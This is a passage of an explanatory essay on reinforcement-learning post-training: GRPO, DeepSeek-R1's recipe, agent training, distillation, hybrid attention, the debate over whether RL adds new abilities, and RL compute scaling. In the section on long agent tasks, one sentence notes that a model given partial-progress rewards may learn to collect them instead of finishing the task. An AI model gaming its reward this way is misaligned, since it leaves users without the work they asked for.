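An older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets the baseline from a second network trained to predict the final reward from a partial attempt. This network is usually about as large as the model itself, so it takes a lot of extra memory and compute. DeepSeek's researchers also argue that such predictions are unreliable for a model that reasons at length, because the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start.

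Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no second network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares the attempts with each other:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update makes the two correct attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely, and it weights each correct attempt three times as heavily as each wrong one.

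| Correct out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt is better than the others and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same is true if all eight succeed. (Strictly, the formula then divides zero by zero, and in practice the program treats the result as zero.)

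This makes the choice of tasks very important. If a model solves a problem half the time, 99% of groups of eight attempts will contain both a success and a failure. If it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, only 8% of groups will, and nearly all the computing power spent on that problem is wasted. More attempts don't help with a problem that the model never solves, which is one reason to ask whether RL can create new abilities or only strengthen existing ones.

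GRPO also limits how much each update can change the model. DeepSeek generated 8,192 attempts at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, so by the later updates the weights differed from those that had produced the attempts. The method therefore stops adjusting an attempt's probability once it has changed by more than a set ratio. It also adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

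GRPO's main advantage over PPO seems to be that it uses fewer computing resources. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on a set of mathematics problems, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well.

### Long written reasoning

In their cleanest experiment, DeepSeek's researchers skipped instruction tuning. They told a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, to write out its reasoning and then an answer. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for following this format, but gave it no examples of good reasoning. They called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

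Over 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. The model's answers also grew much longer. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common, as it went back over its work and tried other approaches.

GRPO can lead a model to check its work more often without anyone asking for it. If attempts that include a check are right more often than those that don't, they get positive advantages more often, so training makes checking more common. Longer reasoning also lets the model do more computation before it answers.

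The researchers describe an "aha moment" after step 8,000, when the model suddenly began to write "wait" far more often. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum length of an answer, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they credit that change with a jump in both length and accuracy. The higher limit may therefore have contributed to the sudden increase in "wait", along with the model's own discovery.

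### DeepSeek-R1's recipe

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output mixed Chinese with English and was often hard to read. DeepSeek therefore built its public model, R1, by alternating imitation with RL. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports how the model performed after each stage. In the table, AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a standard baseline model.

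| Version | Latest training stage | AIME | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Zero | RL only, starting from the base model | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| Dev1 | Fresh start from the base model, then imitation of a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Dev2 | RL with automatic checks and a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Dev3 | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 62.1% |
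| R1 | RL with automatic checks, then preference rewards as well | 79.8% | 87.6% |

About 600,000 of the 800,000 examples were reasoning problems. An earlier version of the model had written many solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept only the correct solutions. The other 200,000 or so examples covered skills such as writing and translation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey later updated to include R1, suggests that preference rewards worked at the end of training only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning robust.

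Imitating the readable examples doubled the AlpacaEval score but lowered the AIME score by 19 points, and RL then recovered most of that loss. The final stage barely changed performance in mathematics but made the answers much more pleasing.

All of this took 147,000 GPU-hours, or about $294,000 at rental prices, not counting the training of the base model. That model had 671 billion weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a medical study. The RL was cheap because it started from a model that could already solve some of the problems.

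R1 was not an agent, however. Guo and colleagues write that it could not use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. They expected to fix this in the next version because they thought a suitable RL environment would not be hard to build.

### Practising with tools

To practise a long task, a model needs a computer in the right starting state, some tools and a way to score the result. The computer has to be isolated, since the model will break things while it learns.

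An early example was Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), an agent for searching the web. It averaged 23 reasoning steps per task and explored more than 200 web addresses. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, and Moonshot attributes almost all of the gain to RL. Developers have since scaled up this kind of training. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in more than 10,000 environments, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot used 51 million small virtual machines to train Kimi K3.

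Long tasks make it harder to tell which actions led to the result. Suppose the agent repairing the calendar app finds and fixes the faulty line on its fifth action, then deletes a file the app needs on its thirtieth. The tests fail, so the reward is 0. In basic GRPO, every action in the attempt gets the same negative advantage, including the correct repair. This evens out over many attempts, because finding the right line will be more common among the successes than among the failures. But a longer task has more actions and still yields only one reward per attempt, so each attempt gives a weaker signal about each action while taking more compute to run.

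Developers have several partial remedies. They can reward partial progress, or score individual actions against a list of criteria, as the Nanbeige team did. The model may then learn to collect these smaller rewards instead of finishing the task. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), one model divides a task among several helpers. Moonshot simplified the problem by training only the coordinating model during RL and keeping the helpers fixed, so it didn't have to determine whether the plan or a helper caused a failure.

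Another approach, on-policy distillation, gives a separate signal for every token. A student model makes an attempt, and a teacher model that is already good at the task calculates how likely it would have been to write each token:

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gave it 0.3, the advantage is +0.69. If the teacher gives 0.05 and the student gave 0.5, the advantage is −2.30. The student can therefore learn which tokens it got wrong, even in a failed attempt. But someone has to train the teacher first, usually with ordinary RL, so distillation transfers a skill efficiently but doesn't account for how the teacher acquired it.

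Many developers in 2026 use distillation to combine specialist models. DeepSeek trained separate versions of V4 for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, using imitation and then GRPO for each. It then distilled more than ten of them into a single model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent model made the same way from twelve specialists.

The reasons for training specialists separately are partly organisational. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which merged its specialists' weights directly, points out that different groups can train specialists on different computers with different settings. Separate training was also meant to avoid spending time on stabilising RL across many kinds of task at once. Joint training is possible, though, and Moonshot used a joint RL stage for *Kimi K2* (2025).

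### An agent recipe from October 2026

NVIDIA gives unusually full details of a recent agent in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), and has released training data along with the models. The larger model, Super, started from an earlier base model and went through these stages:

| Stage | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Distillation from a larger NVIDIA model | 1 trillion tokens |
| Further pretraining, with extra text in Indian languages | 100 billion tokens |
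| Training on inputs of up to a million tokens | 35 billion tokens |
| Software engineering material, including agent transcripts | 65.4 billion tokens |
| Repair of the model's handling of very long inputs | 9 billion tokens |
| Instruction tuning, which also added images | Two stages |
| RL with verifiable rewards and from human preferences | For agent tasks, 64 tasks at a time with 16 attempts at each and a two-hour limit |
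| Distillation from specialists | 30 steps of 512 prompts, then 40 steps of 1,024 |

The software engineering stage came before any RL and used whole code repositories, records of past changes, and logs from automatic tests. NVIDIA applied the same instruction tuning to versions of the model trained with and without this stage. In one scaffold, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, was 48.4% without the stage and 61.8% with it. So a good deal of an agent's skill at acting comes from imitation before RL begins.

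Much of the work in a modern recipe goes into keeping one training stage from undoing another. The repair stage was necessary because the software training had damaged the model's ability to handle long inputs. Its score on a test with million-token inputs had dropped to 33.5, and training on 9 billion more tokens brought it back to 81.0. The distillation from specialists had a similar problem, since some abilities peaked within a few steps and then declined. NVIDIA therefore split the distillation into two stages and taught the abilities that improved fastest first.

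### What the scaffold adds

The same weights can perform noticeably better or worse in a different scaffold. NVIDIA tested several models in two scaffolds each on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. In the first scaffold, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 84.2% and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super scored 78.9%. In the second, DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 64.8% and Nemotron 3.5 Super to 72.4%, which put Nemotron ahead.

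The scaffold controls how much earlier text stays in the model's input. The first BrowseComp scaffold deleted all the earlier exchanges when the input grew too long, so the model had to rely on notes it had saved with a memory tool. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost its earlier reasoning every time the user sent a new message, so in a long task it had to work out again how far it had got. V4 keeps all of its reasoning when it is using tools, but DeepSeek warns that this may not work in scaffolds that present a tool's results as if the user had typed them.

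A scaffold can also improve an agent's performance by using more computing power. NVIDIA ran several copies of its agent in parallel and had the model check the results, which raised the agent's score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 62.7% to 71.9% with no further training. However, the scaffold can only make better use of what the model can already do at least some of the time.

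### Are these models still transformers?

The strongest published models differ somewhat from the transformer of 2017. In a standard transformer layer, attention comes first, then a feedforward network processes each position separately.

Most large models now replace the feedforward network with a mixture of experts. Each layer has many small feedforward networks, the "experts", and a router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) has 2.8 trillion weights but uses 104 billion of them, about 4%, for each token. In each of these layers, the router picks 16 of 896 experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights. A mixture of experts greatly reduces the computation needed to run a large model but leaves attention unchanged, so there is little reason to stop calling the model a transformer.

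Changes to attention are more significant. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the millionth token needs about a thousand times as many comparisons as the thousandth. The model also has to keep a record of every earlier token. This is a serious problem for agents, because their inputs fill up with files and test results.

DeepSeek-V4 keeps attention but shortens the record. Some layers merge each group of earlier tokens into one entry and attend only to the most relevant entries. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and attend to all the entries. With a million-token input, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 and 10% as much memory for its record. DeepSeek says V4 retains the transformer architecture.

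Linear attention goes further. In ordinary attention, each earlier token i has a key k_i, which describes what it offers, and a value v_i, which is the information it passes on. A new token has a query q, and the closer q is to k_i, the more of v_i it receives. Linear attention uses the plain product q·k_i as the weight, which allows a rearrangement:

Σ (q·k_i) v_i = qᵀS, where S = Σ k_i v_iᵀ

S doesn't depend on the query, so the model can add each token to S as it arrives and then discard the token. In Kimi K3, S is a grid of 128 by 128 numbers in each unit of a linear layer, however long the input is. But after 128 tokens the keys must overlap, so the model can no longer recover one token's value exactly. K3 reduces the problem by letting old entries fade and by erasing what S held under a similar key before writing a new value.

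Linear attention is a form of recurrent network, since it carries a running summary instead of looking back at earlier text. Moonshot therefore kept some full attention for exact recall. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports from the released files that 69 of K3's 93 layers use linear attention and 24 use full attention. It also finds that the most common share of full-attention layers in 2026 was about a quarter. Solar Open 2 likewise has three linear layers for each full-attention layer. NVIDIA's Nemotron models combine attention with Mamba, which also keeps a running summary of fixed size.

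The trend is recent and has had setbacks. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* reported in November 2025 that the largest and most capable open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were still all transformers with versions of the original attention. Lynskey's companion article of the same title notes that MiniMax tried a linear hybrid, then returned to ordinary attention for its next model. But by July 2026 a hybrid, Kimi K3, led the open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 57.1 points to the runner-up's 51.1.

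It seems reasonable to count K3 as a transformer, since it still depends on full attention for exact recall and its developers trained it in the usual way. If the first AGI were a hybrid like this, the weak version of the claim would be true, though some people would dispute calling it a transformer. If it had no full attention at all, the weak version would be false, but perhaps not in an interesting way. The middle version hardly depends on what counts as a transformer, because these changes mostly make the same method more efficient.

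### What closed laboratories disclose

Much less is public about the leading closed models. DeepSeek's comparison of R1 with its rivals lists the architecture and size of DeepSeek's own models but leaves those entries blank for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 models. Lewis Tunstall, who reviewed the R1 paper for *Nature*, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that without a norm of sharing such details, it is very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks. Another researcher, Huan Sun, said that other firms should follow DeepSeek in submitting to peer review.

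The rest has to be inferred. The T in GPT stands for "transformer", and OpenAI has discussed monitoring GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, which implies that the model still reasons at least partly in words. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9 on the Artificial Analysis index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9. Moonshot's Kimi K3, built with published methods, was within three points of the best closed model. Closed laboratories therefore evidently didn't need a radically different design to reach their scores, but they may still have one, because two quite different designs could get similar scores.

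The closed models are very probably large pretrained networks that use attention and RL. Outsiders can be much less sure how many of the layers use full attention, how much RL the models received, or whether they contain an important unpublished idea. Such an idea would matter most for the middle version of the claim, because outsiders can judge whether known methods are enough only from the methods they know about.

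## Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves, so RL has to start from what the base model can already do at least occasionally. Some researchers think RL only turns answers that the base model gives now and then into answers it gives reliably. Others think RL can build abilities that the base model didn't have in any useful sense.

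The answer matters for AGI because pretraining data is mostly human-made. If RL only sharpens abilities the base model already has, more RL would bring an agent closer to the base model's limit without raising it. The strong version of the claim would then depend on larger base models and the data left to train them, and the middle version might need a new way for models to explore. If RL builds new abilities, an agent could keep improving through practice after the human data ran out.

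### Counting many attempts

A score from single attempts can't settle the question. A rise from 30% to 60% could mean that the model solves new problems, or that it solves the old ones more reliably. Researchers therefore let the model try each problem many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same chance p of success,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

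In a hypothetical test, a base model has a 5% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, while an RL-trained model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

RL has made this model far more useful, since a user normally wants one good answer. But the model can no longer solve 30% of the problems at all, and the base model could solve nearly all of those with enough attempts.

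Real problems differ in difficulty, so researchers make a larger number of attempts n at each one, count the correct ones c, and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For example, two correct answers in 128 attempts give a pass@64 of 75%.

### The case for sharpening

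Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using six mathematics benchmarks, three for coding and two for visual reasoning. Their models were mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion weights, plus a Llama model with 8 billion. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

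The two models also solved largely the same problems. Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 and its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a batch of about 50 coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues then followed a single GRPO run on a 7-billion-weight model, using one set of mathematics problems for training and another for testing:

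| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, the model improved a lot on the problems it was training on but barely on others, while the range of problems it could solve kept shrinking. The decline wasn't steady on MATH500, an easier benchmark, where pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% before falling to 95.4%.

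The table also shows that sharpening could still greatly improve the model without adding new abilities. The base model could solve 69% of the test problems within 256 attempts, while the RL-trained model got 28% right on the first attempt. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and all of them left a gap of more than 40 points between these two scores.

Distillation had a different effect. A model of the same size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning scored higher than its base model at every k. So a small model can learn new ways of reasoning, but this one learned them from a stronger model.

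It is unclear how far these results extend to the leading models. The run in the table used about 460,000 attempts in total, at 1,024 per step, whereas DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used about 5.3 million with a model nearly a hundred times larger. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k somewhat, but the base model still scored higher. Yue and colleagues describe their finding as a limit of current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration and practice over many steps could overcome it.

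The same crossover appears in newer models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a November report on RL in practice, found that RL training raised Qwen3-14B's single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that the trained model solves "essentially no problems" that the base model couldn't.

### Gains from random rewards

If RL mostly draws out abilities a model already has, the reward might not need to be very informative. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with deliberately bad rewards. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark.

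| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
| --- | --- |
| A correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

A coin toss carries no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4 points must have been in the model already. Shao and colleagues point to what they call code reasoning, in which this model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with the bad rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to about 90% or more.

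The proposed explanation is that GRPO limits how far each update can change the model. Suppose a token's probability can rise by at most 20% of its old value. A token with a probability of 0.1 can then rise only to 0.12. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the limit never holds it back. On this account, random updates favour whatever the model was already most likely to do.

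Code reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation. If every answer had used code, and answers with code had been no more accurate than before, the score would have risen by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%.

More importantly, these results may not hold outside the Qwen family of models. Llama and OLMo models, which had different pretraining, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse. Even the Qwen model gained at most 4.5 points from the weaker rewards on the 2025 AIME, whose questions were written after its training data ended. Correct rewards did clearly better on that test.

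Qwen may have seen the older tests during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, against 3.8% for a Llama model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on bad rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question the gains in several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that RL should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open, because it also cites evidence that the GRPO limit has too small an effect to explain the gains and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too.

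*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo model on strings of random tokens instead of problems and gave it random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. The instruction can apparently bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce.

These results are good evidence that a benchmark score can rise after RL without the model gaining a new ability. They are much weaker evidence that models learn nothing from correct rewards, because the advantage of correct rewards on the newer AIME questions has to come from information in the reward.

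### Lucky guesses

Pass@k has a weakness that helps base models. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A language model can do better with bad reasoning that happens to narrow the options.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. It compared a 32-billion-weight Qwen model before and after RL, using a smaller DeepSeek model to judge each piece of reasoning several times. The base model caught up as usual when only the answer had to be correct. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the RL-trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts.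 Its advantage was smaller on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also argue that RL can improve reasoning when the reward depends only on the answer, just as it can teach a model to check its work. Suppose half of a model's attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the flawed half reach it 30% of the time. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives sound attempts an average advantage of +0.61 and flawed ones −0.61. Training therefore favors sound reasoning, but imperfectly, because flawed attempts that reach the right answer are rewarded too. In their training run, the model came to answer most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, but many of those answers still relied on flawed reasoning.

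Guessing can't account for all of the original result. Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning behind the rarest successes by hand. On an easy benchmark, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right. On the 2024 AIME, it had one for 5 of the 6 problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model had one for 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in coding, where guessing is nearly useless because a program has to pass a whole set of tests. The stricter measure is imperfect too, because it relies on a small model whose judgments are sometimes contradictory and which may mark down a solution for skipping steps. Lucky guesses probably explain some of the base models' lead at high numbers of attempts in mathematics, but little of it in coding.

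### Longer training

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), by Mingjie Liu and others in 2025. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject, usually mathematics, and had stopped before the model could really explore. The team trained a 1.5-billion-weight model for longer and reported new patterns of reasoning, but acknowledged some loss in pass@k. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 review, summarises the result as lasting expansion of the model's abilities on some difficult coding problems and unfamiliar tasks, with plateaus on others.

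Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Beyond*, gave the ProRL models an independent test. They collected school-level competition problems that small models couldn't solve in 1,024 attempts and checked how many an RL-trained version could solve in the same number:

| Training | Problems its base model failed | Newly solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR (RL) | 115 | 5% |
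| ProRL, first version | 115 | 8% |
| ProRL, second version | 115 | 10% |
| Skywork-OR1 (RL) | 99 | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B (distillation) | 112 | 59% |
| Qwen3-8B (distillation) | 116 | 66% |

The ProRL models solved only 9 and 11 of the 115 problems, and luck could explain some of these. If a base model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it will fail 1,024 times in a row about 60% of the time, and another 1,024 attempts might well include a success. Skywork's result is harder to dismiss. Its developers used settings that keep the model's attempts more varied, which fits the view that poor exploration holds RL back. The distilled models started from different base models, so the comparison is rough, but they show that models of this size can learn to solve such problems.

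Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted Manufactoria, an old browser game about building robot-sorting factories, into a new programming language that no model could have seen in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 at each of 100 test problems, so its average chance of success per attempt was very probably below 1 in 4,000.

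Ordinary GRPO failed, as expected when no attempt succeeds. Sun and colleagues therefore began by giving partial credit for each test case a program passed. The model improved at first but stalled after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions. They then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole test set.

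This is hard to call sharpening in any practical sense. But the model relied on a reward that people had designed to give credit for partial progress, and many real problems offer nothing similar. The new skills also had limits. In a separate set of tasks about simulating bouncing balls, RL-trained models did fairly well on harder versions and on new combinations of familiar features, but poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

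### Building new skills from old ones

RL may create composite skills by sharpening the single skills they combine, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so pass@1,000 would be around 0.1%. If RL raised the success rate on each step to 98%, the model would complete the task 67% of the time. The model couldn't learn much from the 20-step task itself at first, but it could practise the same steps in shorter tasks. The paper also warns that training for the highest average reward can erode skills that only a few problems need, which would help explain the falling pass@k curves.

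Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test because researchers can control everything the model has seen. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, used puzzles about transforming strings of letters and found that RL can teach a model to combine functions it already knows separately. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* pretrained a transformer from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, then trained it with RL that rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to collapse several rule applications into a single valid step, and it solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts.

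A simpler method, in which the model imitated its own successful attempts, improved faster at first but then levelled off. It produced many shortcuts, but a large share were invalid, whereas RL kept the valid ones and reused them. RL worked only when pretraining had arranged the simple rules into procedures for shortening a string, rather than just presenting the rules.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter limit using chains of small algebra problems. RL taught the model to handle chains of three to five parts if it had already imitated some two-part chains, but gave no improvement if it had learned only the separate parts. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result. Both results might hold if the models differed in how often they combined skills by accident before RL. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reached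 a similar conclusion in theory, finding that in many settings RL can succeed only if the base model already produces good solutions often enough.

### Does practice with tools change the picture?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that answer in one go rather than agents. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), Zhai, Shao and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight Qwen model that could search a small collection of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality.

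With 64 attempts at each question and up to five rounds of searching, the RL-trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. The RL-trained agent's lead grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. A third version, trained to imitate expert examples on the same training questions, solved only 73.

The evidence that RL beat imitation is fairly convincing, since RL solved nine questions that imitation missed and missed only one that imitation solved. The evidence that RL improved on the starting model is weak. It gained five questions and lost one, and a split at least that favourable would happen by chance about 11% of the time. The RL agent was also slightly less accurate than the starting model on single attempts (33.5% against 36.3%), which is odd because RL rewards each correct attempt. Zhai and colleagues say RL shifted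 weight among strategies the model already had, and mostly changed how the model used what it found.

### What researchers still dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "already in the base model" means. A transformer normally gives every possible text a probability above zero, so strictly speaking it already contains every solution, right or wrong. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof. It is more useful to ask whether the base model could find a solution in a practical number of attempts. By that standard, the Manufactoria and symbol-rewriting models gained new abilities, while short RL runs on mathematics mostly improved abilities the base model already had.

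It remains unclear whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has never combined before, or whether it can find a very unfamiliar strategy without partial credit. The public evidence also comes mostly from models with at most 32 billion weights, far smaller than the leading agents. A larger base model might combine skills by accident more often, giving RL more successes to reinforce, but these studies can't confirm that.

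Human data might therefore limit these agents less than the sharpening view suggests. A new proof can be a new arrangement of familiar steps, so the new mathematics AI produced in 2026 fits either view. The limit should be most serious for abilities whose basic parts are missing from the training data, because the model would then produce almost nothing worth rewarding.

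## How far does reinforcement learning scale?

RL could add new abilities and still stall long before AGI if each further gain took far more computing power than the last. For pretraining, developers can use a simple formula to estimate how much a model will improve with more computing power. RL had no comparable public formula until late 2025, and in the one researchers then found, performance approaches a limit as computing power increases.

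### A curve that levels off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. (A GPU-hour is an hour's work by one AI chip.) They trained models on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. The pass rate, or share of correct attempts, followed this curve:

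R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion weights using RL for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the irregular first 1,500 GPU-hours, and it predicted the second half closely. The fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909. At 50,000 GPU-hours, (10,909 / 50,000)^1.70 is 0.075, so the model had made 1 / 1.075, or 93.0%, of the total gain the curve predicts. At 100,000 GPU-hours, the same calculation gives 97.7%. The second 50,000 GPU-hours therefore added at most about 3 points to the pass rate.

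In pretraining, by contrast, each tenfold increase in compute on GPT-3's curve cut the loss by about 10%, with no sign of levelling off. Near the top of the RL curve, a tenfold increase removes about 98% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, so the pass rate soon reaches it and stops rising. No pass rate can exceed 100%, but this one levelled off at 64.5%. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a pretraining-style power law to the same early data, it wrongly predicted 100%.

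The comparison is a little unfair to RL, though, because OpenAI's pretraining curve came from training ever larger models on ever more text, while the RL formula describes training one model on one set of problems. A language model of fixed size trained repeatedly on the same text would level off too. So the strong version of the claim could still be true if larger models and more tasks keep raising the ceiling.

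In these experiments, several changes did raise it:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard recipe, 8 billion weights | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Longer answers | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Larger batches of attempts | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

The margin of error on A is about 0.02, so the larger model's advantage is clear. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute. Longer answers and larger batches slowed early progress but improved later results, so a short trial can lead researchers to pick the wrong method. Small technical choices also mattered. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This is all ordinary engineering, as we would expect if the middle version of the claim is right.

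According to *Scaling Hypothesis Holds Across Pre-Training and RL*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described RL gains on mathematics contests and code as log-linear, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. The middle of an S-curve also looks nearly straight when plotted against the logarithm of compute, so this trend can't show how much further scores can rise before they level off.

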